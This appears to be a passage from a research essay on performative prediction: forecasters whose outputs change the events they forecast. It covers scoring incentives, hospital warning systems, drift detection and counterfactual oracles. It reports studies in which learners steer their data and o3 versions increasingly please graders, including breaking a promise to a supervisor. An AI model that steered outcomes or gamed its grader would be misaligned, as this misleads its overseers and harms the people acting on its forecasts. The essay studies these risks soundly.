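They call a reduction in the first term learning, because it comes from fitting the world as it is, and a reduction in the bracketed term steering, because it comes from changing the world so that the model's errors are smaller. Suppose the current forecaster says 50% and a rival says 100%. On the recorded outcomes, the rival scores 0.50, twice as bad as the current forecaster's 0.25. Once the rival's forecast is published, steering lowers its score by 0.40, to 0.10. *Performative Power* (2022) makes the same distinction between ex-ante optimisation, which uses historical data, and ex-post optimisation, which counts the model's own effects.

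Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data that a stable model produces never contradict it. A developer whose model forecasts 50% has no evidence in the records that another forecast would score better, and could find out only by publishing a different one.

The clash is this stark because the influence is so strong. If a one-point rise in the forecast raises the true chance by a points, and the stable forecast is still 50%, the expected score becomes

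0.25 + (1 − 2a)(p − 0.5)².

With a below 0.5, the stable forecast is also optimal, but only for evenly balanced events. Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. If heads has a 70% chance without any influence and a is 0.2, the stable forecast is 75%, and 75% of tosses land on heads. The optimal forecast is about 83%, although only 77% of tosses then land on heads. Its expected squared error is 0.183, against 0.188 for the stable forecast. This small gain comes from overstating the probability of heads, which makes heads more likely and the tosses easier to predict.

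*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows that this is the normal case. A proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score, gives the best expected score to an honest forecast when the forecast can't affect the event. When it can, the forecast with the best expected score almost never equals the true probability, except possibly at the extremes, under fairly mild assumptions about how the event responds. In simulations of 948 random worlds with five possible outcomes each, the distance between the best-scoring forecast and the true probabilities averaged 0.10. For comparison, two forecasts that were certain of different outcomes would be 1.41 apart.

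### Refitting can still go wrong

A developer who only refits has removed the reward for steering, but the forecasts may still settle somewhere harmful. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a newspaper's AI that predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, while its readers decide whether to withdraw their money. If the published chance is p, the true chance is

p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% each produce the probability they predict. Repeated refitting moves a forecast of 50% down to 10%, but moves one of 65% up to 90%, so whether the bank is likely to survive depends on the starting forecast. The Brier score is 0.09 at both 10% and 90%, so a developer who chose between those two forecasts by live accuracy would have no reason to prefer the one that leaves the bank likely to survive.

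The people in the training data may also respond to predictions differently from other people. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) analyse models that learn from one group, such as an app's existing users, and then make predictions for a wider population. In the worst case, the predictions come true for the existing users but fail for the wider population. They find a trade-off between changing the world and learning from it, since the more a model's predictions change the data, the less it can learn from those data about new cases.

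Retraining may also never settle on a stable model. Many institutions act only when a prediction crosses a cut-off. For instance, a school might give extra help to every student whose predicted chance of graduating is 50% or less. In an extreme case, every student who gets help graduates and no others do. If the model predicts 0% for every student, they all get help and graduate, so the retrained model predicts 100%. Help then stops, nobody graduates, and the next model predicts 0% again.

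Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, found a way round this that makes no assumption about how people respond. It uses regret, the difference between a learner's total loss and that of the best single model in hindsight. A no-regret algorithm is one whose average regret shrinks to zero over time, whatever the data. Ordinary gradient descent has this property for a wide class of loss functions. Farina and Perdomo proved that if such an algorithm produces models θ₁ to θ_T, and the developer picks one of them at random for each prediction, the random mixture is performatively stable to within

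Regret(T)/T.

In the school example, fitting each new model to all the outcomes so far, instead of just the latest batch, brings the predictions close to 50% and stops them from swinging widely. The guarantee applies to the random mixture of the models, not to the last one. A single stable model may not exist, and even if one does, finding it can be computationally intractable.

Farina and Perdomo offer the result as an explanation of why common training methods don't produce runaway feedback loops. The result is reassuring about oscillation, but stability is a weak guarantee of safety. They point out that stable solutions can have the worst possible live loss, as the 50% forecast does.

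Their result also depends on what "regret" means. Suppose the bill forecaster has been forecasting 50%. A forecast of 100% would have scored a worse 0.50 instead of 0.25 on the outcomes that followed, so the forecaster's regret is zero. If the comparison accounts for the outcomes a 100% forecast would have caused, the alternative scores 0.10 and the regret is 0.15 per bill. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe algorithms that reduce regret in this wider sense by deploying varied models and observing how people respond. Because those algorithms look for the optimum, they reward steering. A developer who says that a forecaster uses "no-regret learning" could mean either kind of regret.

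### Where the reward appears

Suppose a forecaster gives bills a 60% chance of passing, and as a result 58% of them pass. An ordinary training update treats the recorded outcomes as given and calculates how the loss would change if only the forecast moved. With forecast p and pass rate q, that slope is 2(p − q), or 0.04, so the update lowers the forecast towards 58%. If the update also counts the forecast's effect on the bill, the slope is −1.2(p − 0.5), or −0.12, so the update raises the forecast. Both calculations use the Brier score and live outcomes.

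Reinforcement learning on live outcomes follows a gradient that includes the predictor's influence on those outcomes. It needs no model of how legislators behave, because the score for each published forecast already reflects that forecast's effect.

| Update regime | How the developer uses an outcome | Does it reward influence? |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen weights, recent outcomes in the context | As evidence for the next forecast | No, though forecasts can drift to a stable point |
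| Periodic retraining on recorded outcomes | As a label to fit | No |
| Online training by gradient descent | As a label to fit, soon after it arrives | No |
| Choosing between versions by live score | To compare versions, each on the outcomes that followed its own forecasts | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning on live outcomes | To reward the forecast that came before it | Yes |
| Automated selection among many live models | To decide which models to copy | Yes |

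A company that compares two versions of a predictor rewards influence, even if it does so only once a year, while refitting a model does not reward it, even every minute. Frequent updates bring a predictor to its stable point sooner and leave people less time to notice.

Reinforcement learning doesn't have to reward influence either. Turtel and colleagues scored competing forecasts of a past event against the same fixed outcome, so their training, like a refit, didn't reward influence. Training does reward influence if each forecast is shown to different readers and then scored against its own outcome.

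Selection between versions is the easiest case to overlook, because developers think of it as testing. Suppose one version of the bill forecaster always forecasts 50%, another always forecasts 100%, and each publishes forecasts for its own set of bills. The confident version scores better, averaging 0.10 against 0.25, and about 16 bills are enough for the gap to reach twice its standard error. Forecasting 60% instead of 50% improves the expected score by only 0.006, which would take about 1,100 bills to detect by the same standard. Small experiments might therefore miss weak steering, while a company with millions of users could select for it without noticing.

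A developer can avoid this by keeping the candidate's forecasts private and scoring them on outcomes that followed the current version's forecasts. The 100% version would then score 0.50 and lose. Like a refit, this test still favours forecasts that match whatever the current version has caused.

Changing the scoring rule is a less promising remedy. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, shows that proper scoring rules can reward experts for manipulating events, and proposes rules that avoid this in a model where the user can audit the expert. For yes-or-no questions, Oesterheld and colleagues prove that some scoring rules keep the best-scoring forecast as close to the truth as the developer likes, but these rules penalize errors very unevenly. With influence as strong as in the bill example, a rule that keeps the forecast within 0.7 percentage points of the truth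 penalizes a given error near a probability of two thirds about 12,000 times as heavily as the same error near one half. A model trained this way might forecast poorly around 50%. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can guarantee arbitrarily small errors.

### An outer loop that found the hidden incentive

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, gave an early experimental demonstration that selection can introduce this reward. They call performative drift "auto-induced distributional shift", and they call an incentive hidden if a behaviour would improve a model's performance but the training method doesn't lead the model to learn it.

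In their simplest test, a learner predicts two random numbers, each averaging zero, with squared error as its loss. Zero is the best prediction for both. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other will be exactly zero at the next step. Doing this adds at least 0.25 to the learner's expected loss now but makes its later task easier.

Plain gradient descent passed the test by predicting zero, since it only reduces the current error. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. The loss function stayed the same, but with large populations the learners often gave the manipulative prediction. Learners that had made their later predictions easier had lower errors when population-based training compared them, so it copied them. More frequent comparisons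 also made the manipulative prediction more common.

In another test, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating loses the agent half a point now and gains it a full point at the next step. Agents trained only on the immediate reward defected, as intended, but adding population-based training led many of them to cooperate.

Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from past rewards, also failed in 10 of 30 runs without an outer loop, producing mostly cooperative agents. An agent that usually repeats its last move tends to be cooperating again when it receives the benefit of earlier cooperation, so cooperation looks better than it is. This happened only when the agents started from a specially chosen state, but forecasters that publish similar forecasts week after week could have the same problem, because the effect of last week's forecast can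 be credited to this week's.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing users an article increased their interest in its topic, and users came back more often if they liked what they saw. A small neural network learned to predict clicks and chose the top article. With 20 such networks and an outer loop that selected for accuracy, predictions became accurate sooner, users' interests moved further, and the mix of users changed faster. Within a few hundred steps, one type of user typically dominated the site.

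Some drift was inevitable in this simulation because its rules made users respond to articles. The evidence for steering is that networks with an outer loop caused more drift than the others at the same accuracy, but only when accuracy was above 60%. Below that level, they caused less. This suggests that weak predictors can do little to exploit their influence, although a toy website can't establish the threshold for a real one.

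The proposed remedy, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so if a learner makes the next step easier, a competing learner gets the benefit. In both simple tests, this reduced the manipulative behaviour almost to its level without an outer loop, although with ten learners and very frequent selection the agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

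Context swapping did not work on the simulated news site. The copies of the site soon had different users, so a network that moved between them faced a different task each time. Swapping slowed the network's learning when there was no outer loop, and hardly changed the drift when there was one. A company with a real forecaster would have the same difficulty, since it can't copy a legislature. It could rotate models among separate markets or regions, but those would differ from the start, and news of a forecast can travel between them.

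### Pleasing a grader is not yet steering the world

These experiments are now mainly of historical interest. Their learners had no representation of being scored, but current language models can reason about how developers score their work. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied whether reinforcement learning increases what they call reward-seeking, a model's tendency to do what it believes its grader rewards. The grader is usually an automated process that scores the model's outputs.

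Behaviour alone rarely reveals the tendency, because a model that helps the user and one that follows the grader act alike whenever the grader rewards helpfulness. To tell them apart, Højmark and colleagues trained two copies of a model on invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy's documents describe a grader that rewards a certain style of code and users who prefer the opposite style. The other copy's documents reverse these preferences. The difference in behaviour between the copies shows whose preference the model follows.

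They applied this to four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different stages of a reinforcement-learning run that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users, the company's leadership and an invented European law. Their preferences among the other three changed much less. The trend was clear in two of the four main tests and mixed in the other two.

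The most striking result came from a test of honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could then finish its task only by using that tool.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise after reading that the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke its promise after reading that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

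Højmark and colleagues examined several explanations for the change, including that later versions are better at absorbing the invented documents, and found that none adequately accounted for it. The method also gave sensible results on models with known tendencies. On one coding feature, the average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 percentage points for an ordinary open-weight model and 86 for a version trained to cheat on tests. The method was less reliable for a model trained to please users, which still leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four tests.

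This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can strengthen grader-pleasing, at least in coding tasks and without safety training. It is not evidence of steering, because the model in these tests could please the grader by changing only its own output, for example by using single quotation marks or completing a forbidden edit. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the accompanying post by Højmark and colleagues, a user asked a model for an odd number, and it answered 4 because a stray note described a grader that rewarded even numbers.

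A forecaster's grader compares the forecast with an event, so a model can score higher by forecasting better or by making the event easier to forecast. A reward-seeking model will steer events this way only if people act on its forecasts, it can predict to some extent how they will react, and it predicts that it will be scored on what happens next. If the questions concern past events, the model can improve its score only through accuracy or by exploiting flaws in the grading, as Composer did with its broken tool calls.

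Steering also doesn't require reward-seeking. The learners that Krueger and colleagues selected had no concept of a grader, but their predictions still changed the data in their favour.

The two problems could combine in a forecaster built on a general language model. Its developer might train it to forecast using only outcomes it could not have influenced, so that none of these updates rewarded steering. But if earlier reinforcement learning on other tasks had made the model reward-seeking, it might still choose its published forecasts to raise a score it expected to receive. Højmark and colleagues did not test forecasters, so this remains a hypothesis. *Physics of RL*, a post that uses a simple mathematical model, suggests that reward-seeking becomes more likely as the range of training tasks grows. If so, the risk would depend on the base model's whole training history as well as on the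 outcomes its developer later uses to update it.

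## Can drift caused by the predictor be told from drift that would have happened anyway?

A developer who wants to keep influenced outcomes out of training first has to find out which outcomes the predictor influenced. Records of its accuracy can't show this, because after deployment the world keeps changing while people react to the predictions, and both effects appear in the same outcomes. Separating them requires comparing cases that received different predictions, or no prediction, over the same period. Such comparisons can work, but they have drawbacks, such as leaving some patients without a warning or requiring the developer to publish forecasts they don't believe.

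### Two explanations for one record

When the forecaster in the earlier example publishes a probability p, a bill's actual chance of passing becomes 0.1 + 0.8p. The developer retrains the forecaster after every batch of bills. After a long time at the stable forecast of 50%, the developer sees the following results.

| Batch | Published forecast | Share of bills that passed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 55% |
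| 2 | 55% | 59% |
| 3 | 59% | 62.2% |
| 4 | 62.2% | 64.8% |

One explanation is that the base term rose once, from 0.10 to 0.15, perhaps because the governing party won more seats. The rest of the climb would then come from legislators reacting to the rising forecasts. Another explanation is that the forecasts have no effect, and bills became easier to pass in every batch for outside reasons. Both fit the table exactly. The forecast and the date changed together, so more data of the same kind, such as larger batches, can't show which explanation is right. Statisticians call this an identification problem.

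The error curve is no more informative. If the developer had left the forecast at 50%, its Brier score would have stayed at exactly 0.25. With retraining, the score gradually improves to about 0.19, and the developer would probably conclude that retraining had worked.

Knowing which part of the data changed helps a little, since Barboza and colleagues found that drift with different causal origins leaves different patterns. But a predictor can produce the same pattern as an outside change. In an example from *When Predictions Shape Reality*, a system for sorting hospital patients by urgency changes which patients arrive. An ageing population also changes which patients arrive, so a shift in the inputs could have either cause.

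### How retraining magnifies a small change

Suppose that the chance of an event is a + bp, where a is the base term and b is the strength of the influence. If the forecast stays fixed, a rise in a raises the event rate by the same amount. If the developer keeps retraining, the forecast settles at

a/(1 − b),

provided that b is between −1 and 1. When the base term rises from 0.10 to 0.15 and b is 0.8, a forecaster fixed at 50% sees the pass rate go from 50% to 55%. Under repeated retraining, the stable point moves from 50% to 75%. Retraining has turned a five-point change into a 25-point one.

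The multiplier is 1/(1 − b), where b is the strength of the influence. It rises from 1.25 when b is 0.2 to 5 when b is 0.8. If forecasts tend to make their own outcomes less likely, b is negative and retraining dampens the outside change. A b of −0.5, for example, gives a multiplier of two thirds. The effect builds over successive retrains. In the bill example, the forecast reaches about 67% after five retrains and 72% after ten.

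None of the 25-point shift would have happened without the outside change, so we can't attribute it all to the predictor. For a developer deciding whether to retrain, the most useful comparison is with leaving the forecast at 50%, in which case the pass rate would have been 55%. The other 20 points come from retraining and people's reactions to the new forecasts. *Performative Drift Resistant Classification Using Generative Domain Adversarial Networks* (2025) warns of this cycle, in which updating a model causes further drift that the developer must then react to.

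### When successful warnings look like failures

Hospital warning systems face this problem because they are meant to prevent some of the events they predict. Lenert, Matheny and Walsh point out in *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless...* (2019) that a model appears to degrade faster the more it and the treatments it prompts improve outcomes.

Suppose a model identifies 100 patients who each have a 40% chance of deteriorating under ordinary care. Staff give 80 of them extra treatment, which halves their risk to 20%. We would then expect 80 × 0.2 + 20 × 0.4 = 24 of the 100 to deteriorate. The 40% forecast now looks much too high, although it was correct about the risk without extra treatment. Some systems aim to predict this risk. According to *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022), the early-warning system TREWS estimates a patient's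 chance of septic shock under standard care alone.

A model retrained on these records would predict a 24% risk for similar patients. Staff who treat only patients with a predicted risk above 30% would then stop treating this group, and 40 in 100 would deteriorate again.

Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2023), in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models*, estimated this damage using data on 130,000 intensive-care admissions in New York and Boston. They simulated how doctors would respond to a model's warnings, varying how often doctors followed the warnings and how well the treatment worked. They then retrained a model that predicts death. With the model set to catch 90% of deaths, a single retraining reduced its specificity, the share of survivors it correctly leaves unflagged, by 9% to 39%.

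Models also interfered with one another. A mortality model built after a kidney-injury model was already in use lost 8% to 15% of specificity, because preventing kidney injury also prevents some deaths. When both models were in use at once, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%. Drift that is exogenous to one predictor may therefore still be caused by another, perhaps one owned by the same hospital.

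The doctors' responses were simulated, so these figures show what could happen under the assumptions, not what has happened on real wards. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar result from another simulation. Costs rose over time when the risk score was never updated, but rose dramatically when it was refitted to patients whose treatment it had already guided.

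A model's influence on outcomes can also make it look accurate when it is harmful. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical patient with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant. A model trained on data from 2015 to 2020 gives the patient a 9% chance of survival. The hospital reserves a machine that oxygenates the blood for patients with at least a 10% chance, so this patient doesn't get it and dies. Retraining on such deaths further lowers the predicted survival of similar patients.

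Measured accuracy may therefore fall because a warning system is saving lives, or hold steady while the system is causing deaths. Kopanitsa linked the falling calibration slopes of four hospital systems to missing and late inputs, but successfully treating high-risk patients would also flatten a slope.

### Withholding predictions at random

The most direct way to tell the two kinds of drift apart is to hide the predictions for a random sample of cases from everyone. For example, a hospital where 10% of patients deteriorated before it introduced its warning system could withhold the warnings for a random group of patients.

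| Group | Deteriorated in the first year | Deteriorated in the third year |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings shown | 7% | 8% |
| Warnings withheld | 10% | 13% |

The underlying risk, measured in the withheld group, rose by three points. The warnings prevented three cases per 100 patients in the first year and five in the third, based on the gap between the groups. With only the top row, the hospital would have seen a rise of one point and might have concluded that little had changed. The margin of error on the five-point gap is about 1.2 points either way with 5,000 patients in each group, and nearly four points with 500.

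Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues explain that the group of patients who receive a warning but no extra treatment has to be created deliberately. It may seem kinder to use patients whom staff have already left untreated, but staff usually have a reason for leaving a flagged patient untreated, such as signs of recovery that never reached the records, so those patients differ from other flagged patients.

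Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues also worked out how large a withheld group should be if the hospital wants to use it to refit a score. Their example is pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that involves high blood pressure. Aspirin can reduce the risk, and a score called ASPRE helps doctors decide who should take it. For a population with about 400,000 pregnancies over five years, they estimated the best size at 10,271 pregnancies, or 2.6%. A second method gave 13,313, with almost the same expected number of cases, so the exact size matters little. The estimates rest partly on synthetic data because the original records are not public.

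A group of 10,271 would also be useful for diagnosis. It would measure an incidence of 2.4% to within about 0.3 percentage points, enough to detect a substantial change in the underlying risk but not a small one.

The ethical objection to withholding scores is that some women would miss out on one that could protect them. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues reply that the alternatives leave the whole population with a less accurate score. They accept that in some settings everyone must get a prediction, and that doctors there must accept less accurate scores. The argument for withholding scores is stronger where the outcome is mild or ordinary care already catches most cases.

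Spillovers are a harder problem when separating the two kinds of drift. Doctors may learn which kinds of patient the score flags and start treating similar patients who have no score. If that cut the withheld group's deterioration rate in the third year from 13% to 11%, the measured effect of the warnings would shrink from five points to three, and underlying risk would appear to have risen by one point instead of three. Randomly assigning whole hospitals or groups of doctors, instead of individual patients, reduces these spillovers.

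Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that lasting changes in doctors' behaviour are no great concern, because whoever refits the score can treat them as ordinary drift. That is reasonable if the aim is an accurate score for current practice, but not if the aim is to find out what caused the drift, because the predictor caused those changes.

Forecasts are harder to withhold when they are public. A bill has only one outcome, and a legislator who hasn't seen the forecast can hear about it from one who has. The developer would therefore have to withhold forecasts for randomly chosen bills rather than from randomly chosen readers. Even then, a forecast for one bill could affect the outcome of another if both compete for time or votes.

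### Using differences that arise anyway

A staggered rollout eventually gives everyone the system. Suppose northern hospitals start using it in January and southern ones in July. During the first half of the year, deterioration falls from 10% to 8% in the north and rises from 10% to 12% in the south. If deterioration in the north would otherwise have risen as it did in the south, the system reduced it there by four percentage points.

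The argument depends largely on that condition, which an outbreak confined to the south would violate. The comparison also ends in July, when every hospital has the system, so it can't separate the causes of later drift. Lyft's method of alternating between policies can run longer, though the effects of one period may carry over into the next. With either method, early users may react differently from everyone else, as Rodemann and colleagues warn.

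Another approach is to look for variation in past predictions. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* uses each recorded prediction as an input to a second model, which learns how outcomes depend on both the case and the prediction. Ignoring the prediction can cause large errors. In the bill example, 50% of bills passed while the forecasts were 50%, but 90% would pass if the forecaster switched to 100%. A model that ignored the forecast would be off by 40 points, which is the change in the forecast multiplied by the strength of its influence.

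The approach requires a developer to have stored the predictions, but these are not always enough, because a fixed model gives the same prediction to every case with the same inputs. If bills with strong party backing always receive high forecasts, nobody can observe how such a bill fares with a low one. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner consider this an important practical obstacle and call for tests of a prediction's influence that don't depend on identifying its causal effect.

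A developer can create the missing variation by making small random changes to the forecasts. Suppose a forecaster believes that each bill in a set of similar bills has a 50% chance of passing, and publishes 45% for a random half and 55% for the others. With the original base term of 0.10, 46% of the first half would pass and 54% of the second. Dividing the eight-point gap by the ten-point difference in forecasts recovers the influence of 0.8. If the base term later rose to 0.15, both pass rates would rise by five points and the gap would stay the same, so the developer could measure both kinds of change at once.

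These small changes reduce accuracy only slightly, adding 0.0025 to the Brier score if the forecasts have no influence. But they require many cases. The gap reaches twice its standard error after about 625 bills if the influence is 0.8, but only after about 10,000 if it is 0.2. A legislature may not vote on that many comparable bills in decades, although an advertising company could collect as many cases in seconds.

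### Correcting for treatment

Hospitals often can't randomise, but they may be able to correct for who received treatment. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) compares several ways of doing this for a model that predicts unplanned readmission within 30 days. A clinician who sees the prediction either books a follow-up appointment or discharges the patient without one.

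One method gives more weight to patients who received an unusual decision. In the example of 100 high-risk patients, only 20 received no extra treatment, so each would count five times. Eight of the 20 would deteriorate, or 40 in 100 after weighting, so the original forecast was right.

The correction assumes that every kind of patient has some chance of receiving either decision, and that the records contain every factor that affected both the decision and the outcome. The first assumption is more likely to fail when a model is accurate, because clinicians who trust it will treat nearly everyone it flags. The second cannot be verified from the records alone.

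Feng and colleagues tested six monitoring methods and an uncorrected one in 12 simulated settings, where the risk of readmission suddenly rose for some or all patients. The uncorrected method raised the alarm fastest when risk rose for everyone, but it was among the slowest in other settings. It was fastest partly because the model's apparent accuracy had already fallen when clinicians began acting on its predictions.

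Randomising treatment sped up detection when the changed risk affected patients with follow-up appointments, but slowed it when the change affected those without them, because randomisation left fewer patients in that group. The best of the corrected methods checked whether predictions were too extreme for any group of patients. It doesn't assume that every patient could have received either decision, and it worked about as well without randomisation. But without randomisation it relies on complete records of why clinicians chose a treatment.

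### The checkerboard test

These methods measure an influence that the developer already suspects. In *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024) propose a test for developers who don't know whether their predictor causes any drift. It temporarily replaces the model's predictions with a fixed pattern:

1. The developer divides the range of one input into regions, such as low and high income.
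2. For a set number of cases, called a trial, the system predicts "yes" for everyone in one region and "no" for everyone in the other, whatever the model would have predicted.
3. The system swaps the two predictions for the next trial and continues to alternate.
4. For each trial, the developer compares the first 100 cases with the last 100. They record how the density of cases changed where the forced prediction was correct and where it was wrong.
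5. A Mann-Whitney test ranks all these changes together and checks whether one group tends to rank higher than the other.

Suppose a developer alternates between predictions that approve loans for people on low incomes and predictions that don't. If approvals attract more applicants like them, their numbers should grow during the approval periods and stop growing in between. An outside trend, such as rising unemployment, would not be expected to change direction with every switch.

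Gower-Winter and colleagues ran the test 50 times in each simulated setting, with 100,000 cases per run and usually 1,000 cases per trial. When the predictions had no influence, the test still reported influence in 0% to 20% of runs, depending on the setting. They consider this promising, but two tests at a 1% significance threshold, one for each class, should raise a false alarm in only about 2% of runs.

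The test detected strong influence more reliably than weak influence. In runs with self-defeating predictions, it detected the weakest influence 4% of the time, below its 10% false-alarm rate in the same experiment. It detected an influence ten times as strong in half of the runs, and one a hundred times as strong in all of them. Longer trials improved detection because they gave the feedback more time to build up.

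The test worked well under most exogenous drift. Sudden changes interfered with it mainly when they happened more often than the swaps. Slow drift had little effect in the experiments, though Gower-Winter and colleagues note that it could make the test produce a wrong result if a cluster of cases moved from one region to the other within a trial.

The experiments also included two ordinary drift detectors. ADWIN, which here monitored the inputs, detected drift better than the checkerboard test did when paired with a model whose predictions caused the drift. But ADWIN can't distinguish that drift from any other kind. DDM, which signals drift when error rises, missed the drift in every setting, because self-fulfilling predictions can make a model more accurate.

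No suitable real-world data existed, so for the closest test Gower-Winter and colleagues added artificial feedback to three real datasets. Detection was nearly perfect on drinking-water and loan records, except when the influence was weakest. It failed completely on credit-card transactions, of which only 0.172% were fraudulent. This is a serious limitation because many warning systems predict rare events.

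The test can also miss a predictor's influence, because it checks for change that builds up during a trial, as when approvals attract more applicants. If a forecast affects each outcome immediately, as in the bill example, the effect is already present in the first 100 cases and doesn't grow, so the test would probably miss it. The same can happen once a predictor has reached a stable point, because the data have stopped changing. A developer who finds no drift therefore can't conclude that the predictor has no influence.

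The main drawback is that many of the forced predictions are deliberately wrong. A film site could tolerate this for a while, but a hospital can't tell half its high-risk patients that they are safe. Applying the pattern to only some cases reduces the harm but also weakens the test. Detection fell noticeably even when a model that caused drift of its own handled only a quarter of the cases.

### The more influence, the less to learn

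The trade-off that Rodemann and colleagues found between changing the world and learning from it remains even with a very large dataset. They calculate an upper bound on how much worse a retrained model could do in the wider population than the best available model. Such a bound normally shrinks to zero as the number of records grows, but this one does so only if the share of people who react to the predictions also shrinks to zero. If that share stays at 3%, the bound stays above zero however many records the developer collects.

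Rodemann and colleagues illustrate this with 60,147 people in Germany who lost their jobs in 2012. In the example, a job centre predicts who is likely to stay unemployed and offers some of them training. Within 14 days, 1,816 people, or about 3%, had changed in at least one recorded characteristic. From this, they calculate with 95% confidence that the model's average log loss in the wider population is at most 0.3 higher than on its training data. This bound is loose, since always predicting 50% gives a log loss of only 0.69. Almost all of the 0.3 comes from the 3% who changed, and only about 0.01 from the limited sample size.

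In a second example, they simulated a policy that gave training to between 1% and 50% of 41,585 job seekers. The guarantee weakened as more people received training. These are worst-case limits, and a real model could do much better.

Their advice goes against the usual practice of retraining, because the first model, fitted before any predictions affected the data, has the best guarantee. Later records still help estimate how many people react, and so help predict what will happen when the model reaches a wider population.

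But in the theory, predictions cause every change in the data. Some of the 1,816 job seekers would surely have changed within two weeks whatever the job centre predicted, for instance by finding work. If the labour market is also changing, the first model will become outdated, and its guarantee won't cover the extra error. To find out how much of the change the labour market caused, the job centre would still need a group of people whose predictions nobody had used.

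## Can frozen and non-agentic predictor designs stay current?

If nobody used the predictions for one group of job seekers, that group would also give the job centre clean data for training its next model. Counterfactual oracles, one of three well-known designs for safe predictors, learn only from cases like these. The other two, conditioned predictive models and Scientist AI, learn from fixed records of the past. All three can take in current information, though this takes labels, data or computing. Their weak point is how a successor is chosen, because developers or customers who keep whichever predictor scored best in public use are rewarding influence over outcomes, even if no training run does.

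### Answers that nobody reads

In AI safety research, an oracle is a system that only answers questions. It can still affect the world, because people act on its answers. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes a counterfactual oracle, which earns a reward only when nobody reads its answer.

A random draw decides what happens to each answer. Usually the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero, and only then do people read what it said. Occasionally the draw triggers an "erasure". Nobody sees the answer, and an automated checker waits for the outcome and scores it. The reward is

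R = I · S(F, o),

where o is the oracle's answer, F is the true value, S is a proper scoring rule, and I is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise. The oracle gains nothing by manipulating readers, because answers with readers earn nothing. It does best by predicting what will happen if its answer stays hidden.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested this with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. A published forecast changed a company's profit to 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. For a company that would have earned 6 without a forecast, the network learns to predict 6, and publishing that forecast changes the profit to 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8. During training, the error fell to zero on hidden forecasts but not on published ones. If a predictor were refitted to published results, its forecast for this company would instead climb to 10.5,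 the only forecast that would come true when published.

The oracle's 6 would be a poor guide for an investor who wants to know the actual profit, but a hospital would want this kind of answer if it needed to know a patient's risk without extra treatment. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) makes a similar point about warnings, which people hope will prove false once they have acted on them.

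The oracle can keep learning from fresh outcomes for as long as erasures continue, but it learns slowly. If it produces 1,000 answers a day and 1% of them stay hidden, it gets 10 usable labels a day. It could collect 25 labels of the right kind in two and a half days, which is enough to correct a single outdated rate, but 10 labels a day is very little for training a large model. Collecting the 5,120 questions that Turtel and colleagues used would take about 17 months. Hiding 10% of answers would shorten this to 51 days but leave 100 questions a day unanswered. The oracle also has to wait as long for outcomes as any other predictor would.

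The design also forbids asking a second oracle the same question after an erasure, because the first oracle's best answer would then depend on how people react to the second. A public forecaster would therefore have to hide an answer from all its readers at once. The question must also resolve without anyone seeing the answer. For example, an oracle can learn whether a medical treatment works only if somebody tests the treatment anyway.

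*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a variant in which erasures happen only inside the model that the system uses to work out its answer. No user goes without an answer, but the variant produces no hidden answers to score, so fresh labels would have to come from elsewhere.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, can choose only from a short list of approved answers. It earns reward for published answers, so all 1,000 outcomes are usable, but it can also earn reward by giving self-fulfilling answers. Armstrong and O'Rourke advise against asking it any question where its answer could make an unlikely outcome likely.

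### Predicting from dated records

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) treats large language models as predictors of what their "cameras" would show, meaning the whole process that turns events in the world into training text. Users get answers by conditioning the model, which means supplying some observations and asking what would probably come next. Those observations can include today's news, so a model with fixed weights can still give a current answer.

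A model trained on undated text may misinterpret a question about the future. Asked for an article from 2050, it may produce what someone today would write if pretending it was 2050. In informal tests by Hubinger and colleagues, an early GPT-3.5 model often classified news articles dated after 2022 as inauthentic, even when it had classified the same text with an earlier date as authentic. A frozen model that did this would reject the articles meant to update it. Newer models' gains from retrieval show that they do use later news. Hubinger and colleagues suggest training on text in date order, so that the model always predicts later text from earlier text, or labelling every document with its date and source.

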